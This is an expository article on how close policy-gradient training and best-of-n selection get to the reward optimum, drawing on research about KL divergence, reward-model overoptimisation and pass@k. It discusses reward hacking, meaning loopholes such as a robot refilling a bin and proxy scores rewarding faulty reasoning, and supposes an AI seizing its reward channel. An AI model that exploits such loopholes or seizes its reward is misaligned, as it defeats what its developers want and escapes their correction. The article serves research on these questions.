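# Planning, search and best-of-n selection as ways of getting closer to the reward optimum

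## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning never reaches its optimum?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, a scoring rule gives its behaviour a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go, and AI developers now use it to finish training large language models that have already learned to predict text.

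A system's policy is the rule it acts by, usually a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, and the action can be a whole response. The reward optimum is the behaviour with the highest expected score under the reward as written, whether or not the designers like it. If a cleaning robot earns a point for every item it drops in the bin, its reward optimum may well be to tip the bin out and refill it repeatedly. A loophole is behaviour like this, which scores highly without doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage.

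Loopholes arise largely because the score only stands in for the quality developers want. Nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer", so developers collect human judgements, train a second network (a reward model) to predict them, and optimise that network's output. This output is called the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is called the true reward.

How much a loophole in the reward matters depends on whether the system reaches it. Some writers on AI safety argue that the usual training methods never reach the reward optimum, because they only strengthen behaviour that the system happens to produce. Other methods score many candidates before acting, and people often describe them as optimising much harder.

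### Targets and scores

In supervised learning, every training example includes the answer. A photograph comes with the label "cat", the loss measures how far the network's output is from that label, and gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. This works even if the network would never have produced "cat" on its own.

Some theory supports the idea that supervised training can reach its optimum. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) proves that gradient descent drives the training loss of a wide enough two-layer network to zero from random starting weights, getting within ε of zero in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). Experimenters have reached zero loss even after replacing the true labels with random ones. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to deep networks,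 though only for loss on the training examples and only for networks much wider than realistic ones. The claim that supervised training reaches its optimum therefore has conditions too, but they concern the network, and the training target is available from the start.

In reinforcement learning, a policy receives a reward for the response it gives, but no label showing the best response. If the reward is 3, we cannot tell from that number alone whether another response would have earned a 10.

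Policy-gradient methods, of which REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are the best-known, turn such scores into changes in the weights. In the form that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives, and leaving out a constant factor, the rule is:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

θ is the network's weights, and J(θ) is the expected reward of the policy they produce. The left-hand side is therefore the direction in which to change the weights to raise expected reward fastest. On the right, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes that action more probable. The advantage, A(s, a), is how much better the action does than the policy's average in that situation. It is negative for below-average actions, so the update makes them less likely. E is an average over the situations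 the policy encounters and the actions it samples. In practice the algorithm estimates this average from a finite batch of samples, and an action missing from the batch adds no term of its own.

### A response with odds of one in a million

For a given prompt, one response might have a probability of one in a million under the starting policy and get a reward of 10, while every other response gets 1.

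A training run that draws 100,000 samples from this policy has about a 9.5% chance of ever drawing the good response, because the probability of missing it every time is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905. In the other 90.5% of runs, every sample scores exactly 1, and the data look the same as they would if no response earned a reward of 10.

We can also take out luck by averaging the gradient over the actions the policy might sample. Most policies end in a softmax, which turns a list of raw numbers (logits), one per action, into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the average gradient on one action's logit in this single-situation case as the action's probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's mean reward. Here the mean is 1.000009 and the gap is just under 9, so the gradient is about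 0.000009. In supervised training with the usual cross-entropy loss, an example with the same response as its target would push the same logit by 1 minus the response's probability, or 0.999999, which is about 110,000 times as much.

The push varies widely around this average. It is practically zero on almost every draw and close to 9 on one draw in a million. Even when the successful response is drawn, its probability may barely change. In a batch of 1,000, a single success has a weight of one thousandth in the average, so its logit rises by 0.009 at a step size of 1, and its probability stays at roughly one in a million. Practical algorithms rescale rewards and reuse each batch, which makes the push larger, but they still have to draw the response first.

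A learner with access to the exact gradient would reach the optimum. By the same formula, with a step size of 1, it would need around 111,000 updates to raise the response's probability to one half, and this number grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability. So the policy gradient does point towards the reward optimum, but the signal is very weak, and a finite sample usually misses it entirely.

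Some of the distance between a trained language model and its reward optimum is deliberate, because developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood when this training began. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of (new probability ÷ old probability). It is measured in nats and is zero when nothing has changed. A policy that always gave the one-in-a-million response would be about 13.8 nats from the reference policy. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective as expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this objective gives the rare response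 only 0.8% of the time when c is 1, and 98.5% of the time when c is 0.5.

### What the convergence theorems ask for

Textbooks nonetheless contain theorems showing that some reinforcement learning methods converge to the optimum. The classic one concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward for each pair of situation and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this table converges to the correct values with probability one if the environment is finite, rewards are bounded, step sizes shrink suitably, and the learner visits every pair infinitely often. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves a similar result for softmax policy gradients. They converge to the best policy if they use exact gradients, a small enough step size and a separate parameter for each pair, and if every situation has a nonzero probability of being the starting one.

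Convergence can be very slow. Mei and colleagues bound the remaining shortfall after t updates by 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is one in a million, the bound is uninformative until about a trillion updates. Convergence can be even slower when the learner faces many situations in sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs environments where, even with exact gradients and a favorable start, the number of updates needed to converge is the number of situations raised to a power that grows exponentially with the planning horizon.

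Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) bases its argument on the visiting condition. Turner reasons that if convergence were guaranteed without this condition, a learning algorithm could force its owner into drug addiction, because the drug's high reward would propagate back through the value estimates until the owner crossed the world to get it. Real learners are not forced into this because they do not try everything, and an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that training will not make a real agent explore seizing control of its own reward signal either, and that the convergence theorems do not apply "even in spirit". In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment.

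Training in practice does not meet the theorems' condition of visiting everything infinitely often. This is clearly true of large language models, since no training run samples more than a tiny fraction of the possible responses. But the theorems give sufficient conditions, so failing to meet them removes the guarantee and leaves open how close a given system gets to a given high-scoring behaviour. Reaching one particular loophole requires far less exploration than that. The difficulty also depends partly on the training method. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a long corridor with a reward only at the far end, where the gradient shrinks exponentially with the corridor's length. It also notes that algorithms with deliberate exploration solve the same corridor in polynomial time.

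### Loopholes within reach

One objection to Turner is that loopholes can be common. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, the policy already produces longer answers often, so the pattern shows up in ordinary samples within the first few batches. The claim that training falls short of the optimum is strongest for a one-in-a-million loophole.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes reach even a rare behaviour if the reward rises with each step towards it. Suppose the response with reward 10 consists of six choices in a row, and the policy gets each one right one time in ten. If only the full set earns a reward, a rewarded response turns up about once in a million samples. If each right choice adds to the score, the first success turns up about once in ten samples. Training then makes that choice common, and the next right choice again takes about ten samples to find.

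Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a similar result for a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained. When only a fully correct response earns a reward, the number of scored samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the starting model's probability of producing that response. If that probability is no better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the response's length. Giving a reward after every token (roughly, every word) removes the exponential growth, and the number then depends on the probability of each correct next token.

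Experiments mostly agree. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular line from a film. When they rewarded only the exact line, a model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. That is far more often than one in a million, so in practice learning can fail at much higher starting probabilities than the toy example suggests, though the threshold presumably depends on how many samples a run can draw. When the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, models could learn behaviour that had started at negligible probability.

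People who already knew the answer designed that partial credit to lead to it. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports that, on a graph-search puzzle, methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity and better credit assignment all failed if the starting model never produced a correct answer. Mixing easier puzzles into the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. So the small-steps reply holds where the intermediate behaviour both occurs and scores better. Whether such steps lead to an unintended loophole depends on the particular reward, and there is no general reason to expect that they do or that they don't.

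### Close to the optimum, or in pursuit of reward

This debate often mixes up two claims: that a system gets close to the behaviour that earns the most reward, and that it pursues reward as its goal. Turner's essay is mainly about the second. Its behavioural test for a "reward optimizer" is whether the system reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

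A lookup table for noughts and crosses, trained until it never loses, is at its reward optimum but pursues nothing. An agent could also plan to obtain reward and fall short of the optimum because it carries out its plans badly. Disputes over whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, optimises reward make no progress when one side means that it reaches the optimum and the other means that it pursues reward.

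If training includes situations where reward and task diverge, a policy at the reward optimum takes the reward in those situations, and so looks like a reward optimizer there by Turner's test. In the comments under the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that gradient descent will tend to favour "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" over "try to complete the task" in any system that understands its world well, because the former scores better. Steve Byrnes answers that a system may come to aim at the task early on, while reward and task still coincide, and then avoid the experiences that would change that aim. Lukas Finnveden finds this plausible if the two diverge only through some drastic act like seizing the reward channel. He finds it less plausible if small gaps are always present, as with human ratings, where working out what the rater will like nearly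 always earns slightly more reward. Finnveden's point seems the strongest of the three. Like the small-steps reply, it rests on the fact that policy gradients can reinforce only what happens, and small gaps happen constantly. It still leaves open what such a policy would do in situations unlike its training.

Methods that compare candidates by score could change the answer to the first claim, because they treat a rare success differently. In policy-gradient training, a response with reward 10 among 100,000 samples is one term in an average. Best-of-n selection draws n complete responses and keeps the top scorer, so it would return that response without any training of the network. It is no more likely to find the response, since 100,000 draws from the same policy have the same 9.5% chance of including it. Tree search can also raise that chance. It builds a response or a line of play step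 by step, scores where each continuation leads, and mostly extends the promising beginnings, which helps as long as the scores for unfinished work are a good guide to the final reward. If developers then train the policy to imitate what the search picked, the policy can end up producing behaviour that it would almost never have sampled before.

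## How far toward the highest reward does best-of-n selection get?

Best-of-n selection draws n complete responses independently, using the same reference policy for every prompt, and returns the one with the highest score. If several responses tie for the highest score, the system picks one of them at random.

The responses that best-of-n selection returns follow a different distribution from the reference policy's, so we can treat the whole procedure as a new policy. We can then calculate exactly how far this policy is from the reference policy and how much reward it gains.

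### What selection does to the probabilities

Best-of-n selection can return a response only if it appears among the n draws. If the reference policy gives that response probability p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. So selection makes no response more than n times as probable, however high its score.

Whether the response wins once it turns up depends on the other draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of returning a response y, assuming finitely many responses with distinct scores:

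P(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

F(y) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats y. Subtracting the second term removes the cases where y was never drawn. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the top score from 10 to 10,000 would not change the result.

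Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, so each score can be replaced with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's draws that score below it. If no single response has a noticeable probability, the quantile of one draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws falls below a quantile u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its average quantile is n/(n + 1). This is also the chance that the selected response beats one fresh draw from the reference policy, since each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. This chance is 94.1% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000.

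The KL divergence follows from the same picture. The slope of u^n is n·u^(n−1), and this is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u. With n = 16, the factor is 16 at the very top, while a median response becomes about 2,000 times less probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected responses. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so

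KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

### When the formula overstates the change

Researchers long treated this formula as exact. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it to compute the KL divergence for the best-of-n experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Beirami and colleagues proved that when the number of possible responses is finite, as it is for a language model with a length limit, the formula gives only an upper bound.

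Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely responses, one scoring 0 and the other 1. As n grows, selection returns the better response almost every time, so further draws barely change the output distribution and the KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value keeps growing and reaches 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact if scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score. It is also nearly exact for a language model whose responses are all so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one. Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. That probability is usually small for long, open-ended answers, but not for short factual ones. For prompts like "What is the capital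 of France?", the formula was already a loose upper bound at about 20 draws from Google's Gemma 9B model. Published curves that plot reward against this formula may therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is, because the policy has moved less than the horizontal axis suggests.

### How much reward each nat buys

The reward at a given quantile depends on how the scores are distributed. Mroueh proves that if the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution, a policy at a given KL divergence from it can raise the average score by at most √(2KL) standard deviations. The same bound holds for any distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, with a suitable measure of spread in place of the standard deviation.

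The table compares this ceiling with the average highest score among n draws, which is a standard result for the normal distribution.

| Draws (n) | Average quantile | KL (nats) | Average top score | Ceiling, √(2KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

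If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 gets 92% of the largest improvement any method could get with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from that policy, and best-of-1,000 gets 94% of the largest improvement possible with 5.91 nats. Scores with heavier tails would raise this ceiling. Mroueh argues that the ceiling depends on how the reference policy's scores are distributed, so a better algorithm can't exceed it.

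Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a particular distribution of scores. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a response beats one sampled from the reference policy. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2 and shrinks as n grows.

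### The best policy for a given KL budget

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that exactly one policy maximises expected reward within a limit on KL divergence. Under that policy, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. β sets how strongly high scores count, and is chosen so that the KL divergence equals the limit. The KL-penalised objective from the previous section has a solution of the same form, with β equal to 1/c.

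For normally distributed scores, this reweighting shifts the whole distribution up by β standard deviations without changing its width. The shift produces a KL divergence of β²/2 nats, so the policy exactly reaches the √(2KL) ceiling.

Best-of-n comes close because it also multiplies probabilities by a factor that rises with the score. The two factors differ most at the very highest scores, where the exponential factor keeps growing but the best-of-n factor never exceeds n. At 1.84 nats, the exponential policy makes a response four standard deviations above average about 340 times as probable, compared with at most 16 times for best-of-16. This hardly affects the average score because such responses are so rare, but the exponential policy produces a response scoring at least that high 1.9% of the time, and best-of-16 only 0.05% of the time. This difference matters more than the similar averages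 to anyone worried about a rare loophole that scores very high.

Best-of-n selection can produce exactly the same policy as reweighting samples by exp(β × score). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, when scores are continuous, this happens only if there is a maximum score and the shortfalls below it follow an exponential distribution. The score is then a constant plus a multiple of log u, where u is the probability that a random sample scores lower. For a suitable β, this makes exp(β × score) proportional to u^(n−1), the best-of-n factor.

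Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the optimal policy as responses get longer, if n is the exponential of the KL budget. They assume that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend a version of this result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and to rewards that are sums over short stretches of text. They show that the KL divergence between the best-of-n and optimal policies, divided by the response's length, goes to zero as responses get longer.

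I would not lean on these limits to explain why best-of-16 works well, because they require an enormous number of draws.

A budget of 0.1 nats per token over a 500-token response comes to 50 nats, which would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws. The normal-distribution figures and the win-rate result are better evidence of how far best-of-n gets at practical values of n.

Nobody can sample directly from the optimal policy. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that choosing even one token correctly would mean summing over every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length.

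Small changes to best-of-n bring it closer to the optimum. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score), so it usually, but not always, picks the highest-scoring one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that soft best-of-n's KL divergence from the optimal policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. But the constant in that bound grows exponentially with β, so strong optimisation still needs many draws.

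Khalaf and colleagues instead make the number of draws, n, random by setting it to one plus a number from a Poisson distribution. Averaging u^(n−1) over n then gives an exponential in u, which is the shape the optimal policy needs when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that case, their method's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal policy with the same average score.

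### Back to the one-in-a-million response

All these results measure reward against KL divergence, so they don't measure how close best-of-n gets to the reward optimum. The example from the previous section, in which one response in a million scores 10 and every other response scores 1, shows how different the two questions are.

Best-of-1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including the good response, so its average score is about 1.009 out of a possible 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, roughly a thousandth of what the formula gives, because nearly all the candidates tie and selection usually returns an ordinary response. Since there are only two possible scores, no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average score, but the divergence is so small that the average is almost as far from the optimum as it was without selection.

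Nor does a high quantile help. A response at the 99.9th percentile sounds close to the best, but in this example it scores 1.

The number of draws needed to find the good response follows from the chance of missing it every time, (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough to draw

n = (1/p) × log(1/δ)

responses. An even chance of success takes about 693,000 draws when p is one in a million, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a more general guarantee of the same form for rewards that are either 0 or 1. There, a measure of coverage takes the place of p. Coverage is how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses one hopes to find.

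### The price of going further

The number of draws best-of-n needs grows exponentially with the distance it covers. Moving k nats takes about e^(k+1) draws by the usual formula. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, which is about 10 nats. Twenty nats would take about 1.3 billion draws. The formula gives an upper bound on the distance, so covering 20 nats would take at least that many draws.

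Methods that use the same number of draws can also differ in how many nats they move the policy from the reference. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing until a response passes a set score. If one response in 16 passes, this method takes 16 draws on average and beats a fresh draw from the reference policy 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. But it moves the policy 2.77 nats from the reference, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. A developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities therefore has a reason to prefer best-of-n, while one who only wants a high score for a given amount of computation should prefer the threshold.

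Best-of-n also can't build on partial success. In the previous section's example, the reference policy makes six choices in a row and gets each one right one time in ten. Training with partial credit could learn these choices one at a time. Best-of-1,000 with the same partial credit returns a response with at least four right choices about 72% of the time, but it gets all six right only 0.1% of the time, because all 1,000 candidates come from the unchanged reference policy and none builds on another. Experiments are needed to determine how much this difference matters in practice when comparing best-of-n with PPO.

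Best-of-n selection cannot find a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability, whatever its score and however large n is. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but many sampling settings do so by cutting off the least likely tokens. For most loopholes, the practical limit is the number of draws. Selection is good at finding behaviour that the reference policy produces once in a hundred or once in a thousand attempts, but poor at finding anything much rarer.

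### Where developers use selection

Developers use selection both to answer prompts and to produce training data. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs to fine-tune its Llama 2 models. They also describe best-of-n as a strong baseline for methods that spend more computation on each answer, and cite several projects that train a model to imitate the selected responses so that it needs to generate only one response per prompt. Gui and colleagues got only marginal improvement from training on the winners alone, but much better results from a method that also used the lowest-scoring responses. Attackers also use selection, scoring candidates by how well they break a model's safety rules.

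## Does best-of-n selection optimise harder than policy-gradient training?

It is hard to gain more reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference policy than best-of-n selection does. But that divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while a policy-gradient method such as PPO can keep moving away from the reference policy for as long as training continues. Whether best-of-n "optimises harder" than PPO therefore depends on whether we measure reward per nat or total distance from the reference policy.

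### A gold model and its proxies

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods directly. They could not afford enough human quality ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward.

A language model from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions, and the researchers labelled the response with the higher gold score as better. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then raised the proxy score with either PPO or best-of-n and tracked how the gold score changed.

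With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. These curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting policy's score set to zero, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. α and β are constants with separate values for each method. For best-of-n, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as the policy moves away from the start. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). PPO's curve bends more gently because the amount subtracted from α grows only with log d, and it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The PPO formula fails very close to the starting point, where it would make the curve infinitely steep.

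The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tested it on up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the new results well.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so real quality held up for longer, while α for PPO hardly changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gold score lags behind the proxy score from the start because selection partly favours random error in the proxy. They attribute the later fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data.

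One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. A single question is noisy evidence, and the gold model is clearly an imperfect substitute for a person.

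### More reward per nat, but fewer nats

Per nat, best-of-n both improved and overoptimised faster than PPO. PPO used far more KL divergence to reach the same stage.

Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to where each method searches for better responses. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, so its search stays close to that policy. Each PPO step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the KL divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. More training can therefore move PPO further from the starting policy than best-of-n could get in practice.

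A larger KL divergence need not mean more optimisation, though. A model that switched all its answers from American to British spelling would diverge by many nats and might gain no reward. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very few nats. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise, although it works well for tracking a single method.

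At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a lower gold score than best-of-n early on, but its gold score peaked higher. So although PPO was less efficient per nat, it produced better responses in this experiment if training stopped at that peak.

The comparison covers only one family of models and one kind of task, and the researchers mostly used PPO's default settings with no KL penalty. When they added a penalty, PPO gained more proxy reward per nat of KL divergence but no more gold reward. That fits the theory, since the KL-penalised objective is optimal only for proxy reward.

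### Many tries from the base model

The comparison is cleaner in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a final answer or run tests on code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on the results of these checks, usually with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct.

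With one attempt, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on one attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% while lowering the other to 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, but the trained model's average success rate is only 61%.

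Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves. On held-out problems, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1% after 150 steps of GRPO and to 28.3% after 450 steps. Over the same period, the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%.

The researchers tried six policy-gradient algorithms. The trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the same held-out problems within 256 attempts, and some slightly beat the base model. All six slightly beat it on MATH500, an easier benchmark. Long training seems to reduce the share of problems solved more than the choice of algorithm does.

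Pass@k is the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker, which always selects a correct response if there is one. Real selection often relies on a reward model that can score a wrong answer highest, so pass@k is an upper limit on what best-of-k can achieve. A perfect checker is also hard to get when a user asks a new question, since checking a final answer usually requires already knowing it. Policy-gradient training needs the answer key only during training, so the trained model can answer new questions without one.

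Selection is surprisingly strong when the checker is perfect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for about 20 passes through 7,500 problems in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. The table compares one response from the GRPO-trained model with several from its base model.

| Benchmark | Trained model, 1 attempt | Base model, 2 attempts | Base model, 256 attempts |
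|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.5% | 76.2% | 96.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6% | 38.5% | 78.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.8% | 11.4% | 53.3% |

The whole GRPO training run improved results about as much as drawing one extra sample and using a perfect checker to pick the better of the two. By this measure, best-of-256 optimises far harder than GRPO did.

### Does training find anything new?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes correct reasoning more likely but doesn't produce reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, one base model solved 23 with many attempts. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of coding problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

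Later work partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school-level problems that a small model, always choosing its most likely next token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random samples. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improves reasoning. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve artificial problems by working forwards, backwards or either way. Reinforcement learning helped the model with both strategies choose the right one for each problem. Models with a single strategy never acquired the other and levelled off at 50–60% accuracy on harder problems.

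One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

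Wen and colleagues used a language model to judge the reasoning, though they ran it several times per response and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had also checked solutions by hand. For 25 very hard but solvable problems from one benchmark, they found that the base model gave at least one sound argument on 24 and the trained model on 23. These small checks covered different models and mostly easier problems, so they don't settle the matter.

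This reply matters less to the question of optimisation than it first seems to, because the reward depends only on the final answer. A correct answer from faulty reasoning earns full marks, and selection exploits that loophole along with everything else that raises the reward. If Wen and colleagues are right, the base model's lead at large k on the AIME problems is in proxy reward, and the trained model is ahead on true reward.

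Another reply is that researchers stopped training too early or sampled too few responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had levelled off after 3,000 training steps. When they raised the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 512, its performance improved again.

Their analysis of a single update suggests why training with small samples can make a model lose some of its rarer correct answers. An update always favours the sampled correct tokens over the sampled incorrect ones. But if the sampled rewards are positive on balance, it also lowers the probability of unsampled tokens, including correct ones. A token with a probability of 1% is missed by 16 independent draws about 85% of the time, but by 512 draws only about 0.6% of the time. In their simulations, no correct tokens lost probability when the samples were large.

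Chen and colleagues add that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail all 256 in about 8% of cases. Still, updating only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. These updates lower the probability of the wrong responses, which leaves more probability for other responses.

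The researchers then built a method that concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30, and on three other benchmarks it matched or slightly beat the base model. Its single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than GRPO's. All of these experiments trained models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer on one set of problems, so larger models may behave differently.

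*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile the results. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only if the original training had included little of the task and the new problems were just within the model's ability. Popular mathematics benchmarks often don't meet the first condition. These experimental findings fit the theory that policy gradients need occasional successes to learn from.

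### Training on the winners, again and again

Developers can also combine the two methods. In rejection sampling, they generate several responses to each prompt, score them, and fine-tune the model on the best (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This is a form of distillation because the model learns to imitate the selected responses.

A perfect copy of the best-of-n policy would be exactly as far from the reference policy as best-of-n is, but repeating the selection and copying moves the model further away. The first round of selection returns a response below the reference policy's reward quantile u with probability u^n. If the model copies this policy perfectly, the best of n new draws falls below u with probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After t rounds, the result is equivalent to choosing the best of n^t draws from the reference policy, and its KL divergence from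 that policy is about t × log n − 1 nats.

So the distance the policy moves grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Three rounds of best-of-16 take 48 draws per prompt and move the policy about 7.3 nats, as far as best-of-4,096 would. Using all 48 draws in a single round would move it only 2.9 nats.

Real models don't copy the winners perfectly, and this can improve their results. In the earlier example of six choices in a row, each with a 10% chance of being right, suppose that each right choice adds to the score. Three rounds of perfect copying would get all six right only 0.4% of the time, the same as best-of-4,096. But a network trained on the winners from many similar prompts may learn each choice separately. In the first round, the winners get each choice right about 35% of the time on average. If the network learns this rate and the process repeats, the rate rises to about 70%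 in the second round and 98% in the third. A single response then gets all six right about 87% of the time, because the network has combined choices that were right in different winners.

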